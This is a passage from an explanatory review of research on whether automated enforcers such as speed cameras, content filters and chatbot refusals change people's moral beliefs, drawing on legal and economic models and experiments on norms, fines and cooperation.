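# Do automated rule enforcers change the moral norms of the people they govern?

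## What counts as changing a moral norm

An automated enforcer is a system that detects breaches of a rule and responds to them without a person judging each case. Speed cameras have done this for decades. On social platforms, moderation software removes or hides posts that match a forbidden pattern, and chatbots decline requests that their developers have ruled out. People governed by such systems often change what they do. It is harder to establish whether they also change what they believe is right, partly because we must first decide what would count as such a change. A driver who slows down for a camera may have come to think speeding is wrong, or may just know where the camera is.

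### Three kinds of enforcer

Enforcers differ in what they do when someone breaks a rule. A speed camera leaves drivers free to speed and punishes them afterwards with a fine. A comment filter blocks or hides an insult so that readers never see it. A chatbot can refuse a request in words, often with a reason. These kinds of enforcement overlap, since a refusal also withholds something, and a platform may remove a post and send its writer a notice quoting the rule. Enforcement is silent when nobody tells the affected person about it, as when a platform hides a post without notifying its writer.

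In *Regulatory digital artefacts*, the legal scholar Olimpia Loddo (2025) draws a related distinction between devices that regulate by means of rules and devices that regulate without them. Two car safety systems, which can use the same camera to find lane markings, illustrate the difference. Lane departure warning sounds an alert or shakes the steering wheel, and the driver can ignore it. Lane keeping aid steers the car back. Loddo calls the warning "deontic" because it works by conveying a norm that the user may still break, and calls the steering correction "non-deontic". By the same distinction, a dashboard display of the speed limit is deontic and automatic removal of posts is non-deontic. This matters for moral belief because a non-deontic device does not rely on a person's ability to understand a norm and reason from it, so a driver whose car corrects itself has met no standard to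 accept or reject.

The distinction between deontic and non-deontic devices is not always easy to apply. Loddo lists access-control systems as non-deontic in one passage and as deontic in another, perhaps because a login screen both blocks access and tells people that they lack permission. The article is conceptual, and Loddo ends it by calling for empirical work on whether either sort of device influences behaviour. He gives a reason to expect that silent blocking teaches people less than an explained refusal, but offers no evidence that this happens.

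### Four things that enforcement might change

Suppose a forum installs a filter against insults. Members may comply, which means acting as a rule requires, for whatever reason, and post fewer insults. They may also revise a perceived norm, which is what a person believes others do (a descriptive norm) or approve of (an injunctive norm). For example, they might come to think that other members rarely insult anyone, or that other members look down on those who do. They may also revise a personal moral belief, which is what a person privately thinks is right or wrong, whatever others think and whatever the penalty. Compliance, descriptive norms, injunctive norms and personal moral beliefs can each change without the others changing.

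Several terms describe how moral norms change. Internalization occurs when a person adopts a rule as their own standard and follows it without enforcement. An expressive effect is a change in beliefs or behaviour caused by a rule's content rather than its penalty. Enforcement can also backfire through crowding out, in which an added penalty, payment or control weakens a moral motive, or through a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or conduct because someone may be watching or may punish them.

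### A group's norm and one person's conviction

Perceived norms need separate treatment from convictions because a norm can govern a whole group without resting on anyone's convictions. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the definition that much later research uses. Take a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

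1. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. Each prefers to follow R in those situations, provided that he or she believes that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect him or her to follow it (a normative expectation), possibly with sanctions behind the expectation.

The population follows the norm if enough of these people think that the provisos in the second condition hold. Empirical expectations are the same as perceived descriptive norms, and normative expectations are the same as perceived injunctive norms. By this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They avoided these debts because they knew that the norm of returning favours applied.

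Social norms in this sense apply to situations in which private interest conflicts with joint benefit, which Bicchieri models with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). With a player's own move written first, a narrowly self-interested player ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD and so defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks them CC > DD > DC > CD and so does best by matching the other player's move. The norm turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, which becomes a dilemma again once the player stops expecting others to cooperate. An automated enforcer could therefore start or end a social norm just by changing what people expect of one another.

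A moral norm, unlike a social norm, demands at least in principle an unconditional commitment, one that does not depend on what other people do. Bicchieri remarks that she would go on brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, and that she would have reason not to kill people she dislikes even in a world without laws. Whether a rule is social or moral depends on the attitude of the person who holds it, so a rule against insults may be a moral norm for one forum member and a social norm for another. In a footnote she concedes that even the deepest commitments can give way, and cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers. "Unconditional" therefore describes the kind of reason a person has for following a norm, and that person may still break it under pressure.

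Because a social norm rests on expectations, it can persist after people stop supporting it. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but think that most others accept it. Bicchieri cites a study from Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Their stated attitudes had changed faster than the norm they perceived. People might call a shift in either one a change in moral norms, but evidence that one has shifted does not show that the other has.

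### Some hard cases

A driver who slows only at the camera has changed only in compliance, as far as anyone can tell. But a driver behind who was never speeding may see that car brake and conclude that people on this road keep to the limit. If so, the second driver's descriptive perceived norm has changed.

A forum member might stop insulting people because nobody else there seems to do it. This changes the member's descriptive perceived norm (their belief about what others do) and the behaviour that depends on it. Both changes should disappear if the member moves to a ruder forum. If a filter is hiding insults, the belief may also be false, because other members may be typing as many as ever.

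A user who comes to think that using a banned word is wrong has changed a moral belief if the judgement would survive both the end of the ban and the discovery that everyone else uses the word. The user may, however, have always thought it wrong to demean people and learned from the ban that this word does so. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, distinguish factual beliefs from beliefs about what people should do. By that distinction, the user has corrected a factual belief and kept the same principle. The judgement about the word is still new, so it seems fair to count this as a change in personal moral belief, though a shallower one than adopting a new principle.

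A user who obeys a rule but resents it has complied without being persuaded, though compliance figures would count this user as a success. Bicchieri argues that resentment presupposes a breach of expectations that a person considers legitimate, which is why it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer but reasonable to resent the seller who should have known about the defect. By the same reasoning, a user who resents a filter really resents the company that installed it, because the company has acted against a moral belief the user holds, perhaps about free speech.

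### Four tests and what they miss

The removal test checks whether behaviour and judgements persist after enforcement stops. If people broke the rule the week after a camera came down, that would suggest they had complied only because of the fine. Continued compliance is harder to interpret, because people may be acting out of habit or may not know that the camera has gone. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, mention laboratory studies in which a requirement kept affecting behaviour after the experimenter lifted it, but this does not show whether participants' convictions had changed. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* reports an experiment on people who comply unwatched because they regard other people's expectations of them as legitimate. Such people would pass the removal test without being personally convinced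 of the rule. The test can also fail people who do hold the conviction, since people who sincerely condemn bribery sometimes pay bribes.

Asking for private judgements anonymously measures belief more directly and removes the fear of exposure, but respondents may still, as Bicchieri and colleagues put it, "lie to themselves". They favour a technique in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If 20 per cent of a large sample answers "no", then about 40 per cent must hold that view. The coin toss protects individuals' privacy, but it also means the researcher learns only about the group and cannot say whose mind changed. The form of the question also affects the answers. In *Measuring social norms*, Reitmann, Mahé and colleagues (2026) asked young Tunisians for their personal beliefs about women working outside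 the home. Some answered directly and others through a list experiment, an indirect method that gives respondents more cover. The two methods produced significantly different results, above all among men. Either the direct answers were biased or people answered the indirect question carelessly, and how much pluralistic ignorance the study finds depends on which explanation is correct.

One can also check whether people follow the rule where the enforcer does not operate, such as on an unmonitored road or in a private chat without a filter. A person who has internalized the rule should follow it there. But someone may also behave well on the unmonitored road out of habit, or because they suspect a hidden camera. Failure to follow the rule in these settings is also ambiguous. Bicchieri stresses that people work out which norm applies by comparing a new situation with ones they remember, so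 a person may sincerely think an insult is wrong in a public forum but harmless among old friends.

The last test is whether people disapprove of others who break the rule. Someone who merely fears the fine has little reason to think worse of a speeding neighbour. Yet people sometimes condemn violations of norms they privately dislike because they believe everyone expects it, and a driver who has just paid a fine may be angry at another's luck rather than at the speeding. Silence is also weak evidence that people don't disapprove, since reproaching a stranger can be unpleasant or risky. Nor do people who behave well always become readier to police others. Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms*, found that top-down incentives to cooperate fostered prosocial behaviour but not norm enforcement, though both outcomes are forms of behaviour rather than moral attitudes.

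All of these tests are better at detecting fear of a penalty than at separating conviction from a perceived norm. To separate those two, Bicchieri and colleagues recommend changing what people believe others do or approve of, in an experiment or a short fictional scenario, and checking whether their choices change too. If they do, the rule was at least partly a social norm for those people. If they don't, conviction becomes a more likely explanation, although self-interest would produce the same result.

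### How researchers measure perceived norms

The simplest way to measure a perceived norm is to ask people what others do or approve of, but respondents have little reason to guess carefully and tend to project their own views. Economists therefore often pay for accuracy. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews the two established techniques. In opinion matching, participants first say whether they think someone should take a certain action, such as splitting money equally with a stranger. They then guess how many other participants said yes, and earn money if they are right. The first answer measures a personal belief, and the guess measures a perceived injunctive norm. In the other technique, a coordination game that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013, participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, usually on a four-point scale from "very socially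 inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. Participants gain nothing by reporting a private opinion that others do not share, so the ratings should converge on what the group recognises as its norm.

These methods give fairly stable results when people judge how to divide money. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, compared five versions with 751 American participants. In every version, people rated taking money from a stranger as less appropriate than failing to give it, even when both players ended up with the same amounts. But about half of those playing the paid coordination game misunderstood the task at first. Payment may matter less than economists once assumed. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, found no significant difference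 between paid ratings and unpaid statements of belief, though that experiment also used the division of money, where private opinion and perceived norm largely coincide. In Tunisia, Reitmann and colleagues asked about women's work, a more contentious subject, and found that respondents distinguished their own beliefs from those of others only when paid for accuracy. The Tunisian study is probably the better guide for research on enforcers, which has to detect differences between personal beliefs and perceived norms. Charness and colleagues warn that both established techniques work less well when personal beliefs diverge from the group's norm and when norms are changing, as they may well be in the months after a new camera or filter is introduced.

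## How a law can change what people think is right

When a government bans an act and sets a fine for it, the act becomes more expensive, and people also learn that the government disapproves of it. Economists traditionally studied the expense. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein focused on the disapproval, arguing that lawmakers make statements through the law and that these statements can shift social norms independently of any penalty. The distinction matters for automated enforcers because a speed camera mostly changes the expense of speeding and leaves the disapproval expressed by the law unchanged.

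### Why a ban might persuade anyone

Legal scholars Robert Cooter and Richard McAdams, who developed the idea, proposed ways it could work. In the simplest, a law gives people information. Most people have only a rough idea of what others approve of, while legislators who want to keep their seats have good reason to find out. A new ban is therefore some evidence that many people disapprove of the act. It may also be evidence that the act is harmful, if people assume that the government looked into it first.

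A ban can also help people coordinate. Suppose a resident smokes in a shared stairwell and a neighbour hates it. The neighbour keeps quiet because they don't know whether anyone else would back a complaint, and the smoker takes the silence for consent. Once the law forbids smoking in stairwells, both know who should give way, and each knows that the other knows. The smoker may then go outside, even if no official ever visits the building and neither resident has changed their mind about smoke.

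People can respond to new information or coordinate with each other without forming a new conviction, but Cooter thought that law could sometimes help to produce one. *Preference Change and Behavioral Ethics* (Feldman and Kaplan, 2021) summarises his argument that lawmakers can draw on conventional morality, existing social norms and close relationships to get people to internalize a rule, after which the state no longer needs to enforce it. Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser reply that law gives people new information but doesn't change their preferences. Feldman and Kaplan doubt that law can improve people's ethics without help from other institutions. They add that someone may sincerely prefer to behave ethically and still behave badly, out of habit or because biased reasoning keeps them from noticing the moral question. For example, an employer could give up a prejudice but continue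 to discriminate.

Part of the dispute between Cooter and his critics is about terminology. If a gardener learns from a ban that a pesticide kills bees, and now thinks spraying it is wrong, her moral belief has changed in the same shallow way as that of the forum user who learns from a ban that a word is demeaning.

Many scholars think that norms usually come first and laws follow. Lane and colleagues cite several of them, along with others who think that a law changes behaviour only if it fits the community's moral intuitions. If norms do come first, a survey showing that people condemn illegal acts is no evidence that the law influenced them. Outside events can also move law and opinion together. For example, news that second-hand smoke causes disease might turn people against smoking and prompt a ban in the same year, and the ban would then seem to have changed people's opinion.

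### A model of who complies

Two economists, Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, bring values, penalties and reputation together in one condition. In simplified form, a person complies if

v ≥ c − y − μD

Here v is the strength of the person's own motive to do the right thing, c is the cost of complying and y is the fine for not complying. In the last term, which is about image, D is the gap in esteem between people who comply and people who don't, measured as the difference in the average v that observers attribute to each group, and μ is how much people care about that esteem.

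Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population, with c = 0.9, μ = 0.4 and D = 0.5. Image is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Without a fine, people comply if their v is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so 30 per cent comply. A fine of 0.3 lowers the cutoff to 0.4, and 60 per cent comply.

| Situation | Lowest v that complies | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.7 | 30% |
| Fine of 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
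| Fine withdrawn, values unchanged | 0.7 | 30% |
| Fine withdrawn, everyone's v up by 0.1 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Fine withdrawn, values unchanged, μ up to 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |

If the fine did not change people's values, compliance falls straight back to 30 per cent when the fine ends. If the period of the fine left everyone's v 0.1 higher, values now run from 0.1 to 1.1 and compliance settles at 40 per cent. A fine of 0.1 would have had the same effect on the original population. Bénabou and Tirole prove this equivalence for their general model. Since fines are costly to impose, an authority might therefore prefer to shift values if it can.

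The last row shows a problem for the removal test. Compliance also settles at 40 per cent in this case, although nobody's values have changed and people have only come to care more about what others think of them. Someone who observed only behaviour could not tell this population from one with stronger convictions.

Assuming an even spread of values also fixes D at 0.5, however many people comply. With a cutoff of 0.7, compliers have an average v of 0.85 and the rest average 0.35; with a cutoff of 0.4, the averages are 0.7 and 0.2. In a more realistic population, most people have middling values and a few have very high or very low ones. D is then smallest when both complying and not complying are common, because observers learn little from either. When almost everyone complies, the few who don't comply look very bad, and every additional complier makes them look worse. In that range, a small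 fine or a small loss of goodwill can have a large effect.

Britain lost some taxpayers' goodwill when it introduced a very unpopular poll tax in 1990. Bénabou and Tirole describe work by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023), which found that about 97 per cent of people paid their local taxes before the change. Evasion then jumped to about 15 per cent, and it was still above its old level in 2009, although the poll tax had ended in 1993. These figures measure only behaviour, and they fit a model in which people keep evading because evasion has become less shameful, whatever they now think of the tax.

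In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a law works by changing what people believe about their society. When a lawmaker knows more than the public, the choice of fine reveals some of that knowledge. If the lawmaker knows that nearly everyone already behaves well, a low fine indicates this, because it suggests that shame already produces most of the compliance. If the lawmaker knows how much harm the act does, a high fine signals that the harm is large. People who care about consequences then have a stronger motive to comply, even though they care about others no more than before.

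The choice of fine cannot show how closely citizens watch and judge one another. Every lawmaker would like people to believe that their neighbours are vigilant, and a lawmaker who knows this is false can set a low fine as easily as one who knows it is true, so a low fine does not prove vigilance.

A rule's effect also depends on who chooses it. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006), which Bénabou and Tirole cite, players could contribute to a common pot or keep their money. A penalty too small to deter anyone raised contributions significantly when the players had voted for it, but had no effect when the experimenters imposed it. More votes in favour led players to expect higher contributions from each other. The experiment measured players' behaviour and their expectations of others, so the norm that changed was a descriptive perceived norm.

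### Just inside and just outside the limit

Lane and colleagues wanted to separate the influence of law on norms from the influence of norms on law, so they looked for acts that differ in almost nothing but legality. For example, a British shopkeeper can legally sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month, but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. A norm older than the law is very unlikely to distinguish between these customers, so if people judge the second sale much more harshly, the law is probably the reason.

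Lane and colleagues wrote stories of this kind about five legal limits and mixed them with ten unrelated stories to disguise the purpose. Each participant saw only one version of each story. Most participants played the paid coordination game or made paid guesses under opinion matching, so the main results concern perceived injunctive norms. Ratings were on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate), with points about 0.67 apart. The study was published in 2023 and had about 7,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. The figures in the table come from the British samples in the team's 2021 working paper, and each range covers the results from different samples and methods.

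| Story | Just legal, then just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | One month over the age limit, one month under | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Sexual activity with a younger person | One month over the age of consent, one month under | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €100 below the limit, €100 above | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol, 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
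| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph, 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

In the stories about alcohol, consent and cash, the legal limit lowered the act's rating by more than one point on the scale. The effect was weaker for driving. Among British students, the speed limit had no significant effect and the drink-driving limit had only a marginal one. In the general population, both effects were significant but about half as large as those in the other three stories. Among 248 Chinese students, the speed limit had a strong effect, while the drink-driving limit had no significant effect.

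Any number mentioned in a story might produce such a jump, so Lane and colleagues also ran a version with an extra, invented limit. In one example, a petition said that driving at up to 75 mph was appropriate and anything faster was not. In seven of ten tests, the invented limit had no significant effect. The clearest exception was drink-driving, where a limit attributed to scientists lowered ratings about as much as the legal limit did with one of the two methods. The modest result for drink-driving may therefore have little to do with the law itself.

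Lane and colleagues explain their results by what lawbreaking reveals about a person. Someone who drives at 71 mph accepts the risk of a penalty that a driver at 69 mph does not face, so observers infer that the faster driver cares less about others. In a further experiment with 2,767 people, participants expected those just over a limit to be less trustworthy and less honest, and to a smaller extent less altruistic, than those just under it. The inference should be weaker when a person might have broken the law by accident, or when the police cannot measure the offence accurately. Participants thought both were more often true of driving offences, and those who thought so tended to show smaller effects. The results may also arise because people think one should simply obey the law. Lane and colleagues do not rule this out, but they note that a general duty to obey should lower ratings equally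 for every law.

In one British sample, 342 people gave their own opinions instead of guessing at other people's, and their ratings dropped at the limits in much the same way. This suggests that law affects personal beliefs as well as perceived norms. But someone who thinks 71 mph is wrong because the limit is 70 would presumably stop thinking so if the government raised the limit to 80. The design measures only the drop at the limit, so it cannot show whether the law has also made people think worse of fast driving in general, which would be closer to internalization.

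*Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, tested whether the effect depends on gender or race. It used about 4,000 online participants and again found that laws shift social norms, with little difference between groups.

### When the law itself changed

A daily survey was already under way in Britain when the government announced the first COVID-19 lockdown on 23 March 2020. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) compares people interviewed before and after the announcement. The share who believed that others thought social distancing important rose sharply. The researchers attribute most of this change in perceived norms to information, because people had underestimated how much support there was for distancing (an example of pluralistic ignorance) and the law brought their estimates closer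 to the truth. This could happen without any change in people's own views of distancing.

Alarming news arrived in the same weeks, and studies of this design always leave some doubt about whether the law or the surrounding events caused the change. The lockdown is still instructive because people's beliefs about one another changed even though enforcement was light. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, the researchers note that Britain enforced its rules less strictly than other countries did, which they think made a direct effect on the norms themselves less likely.

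Berneri, Larcom and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of law on moral and social norms*, studied a different pandemic rule, the requirement to wear a facemask, for which fines varied within the United Kingdom. They measured what people said they would do, their moral norms (roughly, personal moral beliefs) and social norms. Whether going without a mask was illegal affected all three, but the researchers found no evidence that the size of the fine affected any of them. That doesn't prove that fines never matter, and what people say they would do is a weak guide to what they do in a shop. Still, no other study here compares the existence of a rule with the strength of its penalty so directly.

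An older result about behaviour is consistent with this. Lane and colleagues describe a study by Funk (2007) of four Swiss cantons that abolished the legal duty to vote. Turnout fell afterwards, even though the fine for not voting had been less than a dollar in most cases, far too little to explain why people had voted. Funk did not measure norms or beliefs, so the voters may have lost a sense of duty, or may just have concluded that nobody would now think badly of them for staying at home.

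Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, avoided the problem of surrounding events by hiring data entry workers and randomly assigning them to transcribe news reports of either progressive or conservative American court decisions on obscenity. Transcribing reports of progressive rulings made workers' own sexual attitudes more liberal and shifted their perception of the norm, but did not change their self-reported behaviour. The law had these effects even though none of the workers faced any penalty. Some of the effect may be due to the journalists' wording, though, because the workers learned of the rulings from news reports.

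### Judging the same act with and without a ban

The most direct evidence on personal moral belief comes from experiments that change an act's legal status but nothing else about it. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four such experiments, which Kara-Yakoubian ran with Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker and published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. Across the experiments, 1,053 people in Canada read about acts ranging from hunting deer and leaving a shopping cart behind to burning a national flag and uttering a racial slur. The acts took place in invented countries so that participants would have no prior opinion of the law there. Participants rated how wrong each act was on a seven-point scale and how moral the person who did it was.

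In all four experiments, participants judged an act to be more wrong, and the person less moral, if they read that it was illegal. An earlier version of the paper, *Between Law and Conscience*, reported the same result from three experiments with 1,226 participants. In the later experiments, the effect persisted when the person had broken the law unintentionally, so it is unlikely that participants were only condemning defiance. It also persisted when a totalitarian government had made the law without giving citizens any say. This is surprising if laws change moral judgments by showing what the public thinks, because a law made that way is poor evidence of public opinion. Participants may instead have treated illegality as a quick sign that an act is wrong, and in three of the four experiments the effect was larger among those who regarded respect for authority as a virtue. The governments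 in these experiments were made up of humans, and a law written by a machine might not have the same effect.

In the fourth experiment, some participants were also told whether local residents considered the act acceptable. Legality had most influence when it agreed with local opinion, and no significant effect when the two conflicted. Scholars who think norms come first could fairly take this as support, because it suggests that a law can reinforce a judgement people are already inclined to make but has trouble reversing one. The legal scholars Bilz and Nadler, reviewing the psychology of how law shapes moral attitudes, also warn of a backlash in behaviour when a law departs too far from what a community believes.

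Learning how officials handled a particular case can also affect moral judgement. In the four studies of *Law and moral order*, participants read about ethically questionable conduct and then learned that the authorities had indicted, convicted or exonerated the person, or had closed the case without charges. In their own moral judgements, participants rated the conduct as more permissible after an exoneration or a closed case than after an indictment or a conviction. It made little difference whether a court or a prosecutor had made the decision.

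Participants made all these judgements minutes after reading a short text, and they were judging people they would never meet. The experiments show that an act's legality affects people's own moral judgement of it. It is unknown whether that judgement would last a year after the law ended.

### What a camera or filter adds to a rule

A speed camera raises the chance of being fined but leaves the speed limit and its sign unchanged. In Bénabou and Tirole's condition, this raises y, if y is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The camera could therefore raise compliance from 30 to 60 per cent, and compliance could fall back to 30 per cent once the camera was removed. In the studies that found changes in belief, the changes came when people learned that a rule existed or what a court had decided. Enforcement was light during the lockdown, and there was none in the obscenity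 experiment. A machine that only raises the chance of being caught may add little to effects of this kind. None of the studies varied that chance, so this is an inference from what did change beliefs and perceived norms.

There are theoretical reasons to expect automated enforcement to strengthen this effect. In Lane and colleagues' model, people lose more esteem for crossing the legal limit when enforcement is stricter and more accurate, because breaking a rule despite near-certain punishment reveals more about a person's character than breaking it when they expect to get away with it. A camera also measures speed precisely, which should weaken the excuse that nobody can tell 69 mph from 71. There is little evidence for this so far. Lane and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that police tolerance reduces the effect. Part of the loss of esteem in their model also depends on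 a criminal record that strangers can see, which a fine sent privately by post would not create.

People may also draw conclusions from the decision to install an enforcer. Drivers who see a new camera on a bend might infer that people have died there, which would give them more reason to slow down. They might equally infer that everyone speeds on that road. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) in which pairs of players did best if both worked hard, and some faced a sanction for shirking. When the experimenters imposed the sanction, players worked harder and expected more of their partners. When a third party who had watched an earlier round chose to impose it, players who had been working hard took it as a sign that others were shirking, became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. This differs from crowding out because the players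 changed their expectations of one another.

Cheap enforcement may also give authorities less reason to persuade. Bénabou and Tirole find that a lawmaker gains from adjusting a fine to send a message only when fines and other incentives are costly to use. If they cost nothing, the lawmaker can get the desired compliance from the fine alone. An operator who can remove every forbidden post for almost nothing is in a similar position, and may see little point in explaining the rule to the people who break it. If the filter also removes posts without notice, those people may never learn that the rule exists, in which case it cannot persuade them.

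## When enforced compliance turns into conviction

In the studies of law, people's beliefs changed when they learned that a rule existed, and strict enforcement seemed to add little. But those studies mostly looked at how people respond to a rule, not at whether years of obeying it change them. Someone who slows for the same camera twice a day for three years complies about two thousand times, and that much practice might change their beliefs in either direction. One driver may come to feel that the lower speed is the proper one for that road, while another may come to think of speeding as something that costs £100.

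### How a penalty could build or weaken a conviction

The simplest way people internalize an enforced rule is through habit. A person repeats an act under threat of a penalty until it becomes automatic and no longer depends on thinking about the penalty. But habit alone is not conviction, since a driver can slow down automatically and still see nothing wrong with speeding.

Enforcement can also influence people through the behaviour of others. If a penalty makes strangers behave better, a person living under it is treated well more often, comes to expect good treatment and may feel inclined to return it. That expectation is a perceived descriptive norm, and it changes first. A sanction bears more directly on personal moral belief when people take it as disapproval. Even then, a child sent out of the room for hitting may learn only that the teacher is cross, unless the child accepts the judgement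 that hitting is wrong.

Penalties can also weaken a conviction that people already hold. Take a borrower who returns library books promptly out of consideration for the next reader. Once the library charges 20p for each late day, the borrower may start to ask whether another day is worth 20p. This is called crowding out. The borrower may also resent the charge as a sign that the library doesn't trust its readers. Or they may keep returning books on time but decide that they do it to avoid the charge, and that they never cared much about the next reader. Psychologists call this overjustification.

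Several of these processes can operate at once, so an experiment usually shows only which of them was stronger.

### What fines left behind in one experiment

Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, tested whether fines still affect people after the fines end. Forty-six students and staff at the École Polytechnique in France played a series of prisoner's dilemmas. If both players cooperated, they earned 40 tokens each, and if both defected, they earned 35 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the pairs would play another; otherwise, everyone moved to a new partner. Before each pairing, the computer decided at random whether it would fine players 10 tokens for every defection, which made it in effect a small automated enforcer.

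In pairings after the thirteenth, players cooperated about 5 percentage points more often if their previous pairing had carried a fine. The increase seemed to come from the previous partner's behaviour rather than the fine itself. Players whose last partner had cooperated were 13 points more likely to cooperate with the next one, a pattern known as indirect reciprocity, and once Galbiati and colleagues accounted for this, the earlier fine had no significant effect of its own. Players also cooperated about 5 points more often if their last partner had faced a fine in the pairing before that, even though the players themselves had not faced that fine.

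This is good evidence for the route through other people. It is no evidence for the route through habit, but about fifteen minutes of play is hardly long enough to form a habit. The experiment also measured only behaviour, and a player may pass on a kindness without coming to think that defecting is wrong.

In *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2024), the same three economists later went back to the early pairings, up to the seventh, and found the opposite. Among players currently facing a fine, 54 per cent cooperated if their previous pairing had carried no fine, compared with 38 per cent if it had. At this stage, players were still learning what sort of people they were playing with, and what they could learn from a partner's behaviour depended on whether that partner had faced a fine.

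| What the previous partner did | Share who then cooperated with a new partner |
|---|---|
| Cooperated without a fine | 69% |
| Cooperated under a fine | 49% |
| Defected without a fine | 28% |
| Defected under a fine | 15% |

A partner's cooperation is strong evidence that they are inclined to cooperate when there is no fine, but weaker evidence under a fine, because they may only have wanted to avoid paying it. Defection under a fine is the strongest evidence that a partner is not inclined to cooperate, since they defected even though it cost more. Counting the last five pairings together, Galbiati and colleagues estimate that replacing one partner who had defected without a fine with one who had cooperated without a fine raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Replacing the same partner with one who had cooperated under a fine raised it by about 5 points, while replacing them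 with one who had defected under a fine lowered it by about 3.

The economists think that past fines lowered early cooperation mainly because they let players learn sooner how uncooperative their group was. Participants had expected a more cooperative group, and even under a fine, cooperation fell from 69 per cent in the first pairing to 41 per cent by the thirteenth. In a cooperative group, the economists' model predicts that past fines would lower cooperation for a different reason, by making it harder for players to discover that most people would have cooperated anyway.

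The two papers are compatible. When the later analysis controlled for what players had learned about the group, a recent fine was again followed by about 5 points more cooperation, though this estimate was uncertain in a version with more controls. Fines seem to have helped once players knew one another's character but hurt while they were still guessing. With 46 participants, the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight.

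### What good behaviour reveals when everyone is watched

Bayes' rule shows how quickly the evidence disappears as enforcement tightens. Suppose that half of a population sincerely accepts a rule and always follows it, and that a fraction q of the rest also comply, purely because of the penalty. The probability that someone who complies is sincere is then

P(sincere given compliance) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q)

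If enforcement is weak and q is 0.2, the probability is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, so an observer who sees a stranger comply can be fairly confident that the stranger believes in the rule. If the penalty is heavy and detection nearly certain, q might be 0.95, and the probability falls to 0.5/0.975, or 0.51. That is barely above the observer's starting estimate of 0.5, so the observer learns almost nothing about what the stranger believes.

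Learning about a whole community becomes slower still. A newcomer might think it equally likely that 70 per cent or 30 per cent of residents sincerely accept a rule. At q = 0.2, 76 per cent of people comply in the more sincere community and 44 per cent in the other, so the newcomer can be 90 per cent confident of being in the more sincere one after seeing about four people comply in a row. At q = 0.95, the rates are 98.5 and 96.5 per cent, and the newcomer has to see about 107 people comply in a row to be equally confident.

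Violations still give information about people's motives when a rule is enforced. In the earlier example based on Bénabou and Tirole's condition, a fine lowered the average moral motive among those who still broke the rule from 0.35 to 0.2. People under strict enforcement may therefore learn a lot about the few who don't care about the rule and very little about the many who do, which could lead to pluralistic ignorance.

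The same calculation applies when people judge themselves. Someone who has never had the chance to break a rule with little risk of a penalty has little evidence about whether they would, and may reasonably attribute their good record to the penalty. This is the overjustification process again, and it doesn't require people to be irrational.

The result depends on q, not only on detection. If a camera caught every speeder but fined each one a penny, q would stay low, and keeping to the limit would still reveal something about a driver.

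### Punishing with and without a reason

In Galbiati and colleagues' experiment, players lost tokens without anyone expressing disapproval. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested punishment and messages separately and together, with 144 students in Valencia. In fixed groups of four, each student received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot that benefited the whole group. For the first ten rounds, nobody could punish or send messages. For the next ten, members of some groups could punish by paying 1 token to take 3 from another member. Members of other groups could send a message of the form "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons attached: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. In a third set of groups, members could do both. Nobody could do either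 in the last ten rounds, which makes this a removal test.

| What members could do in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution in rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Send a message only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Punish and send a message | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

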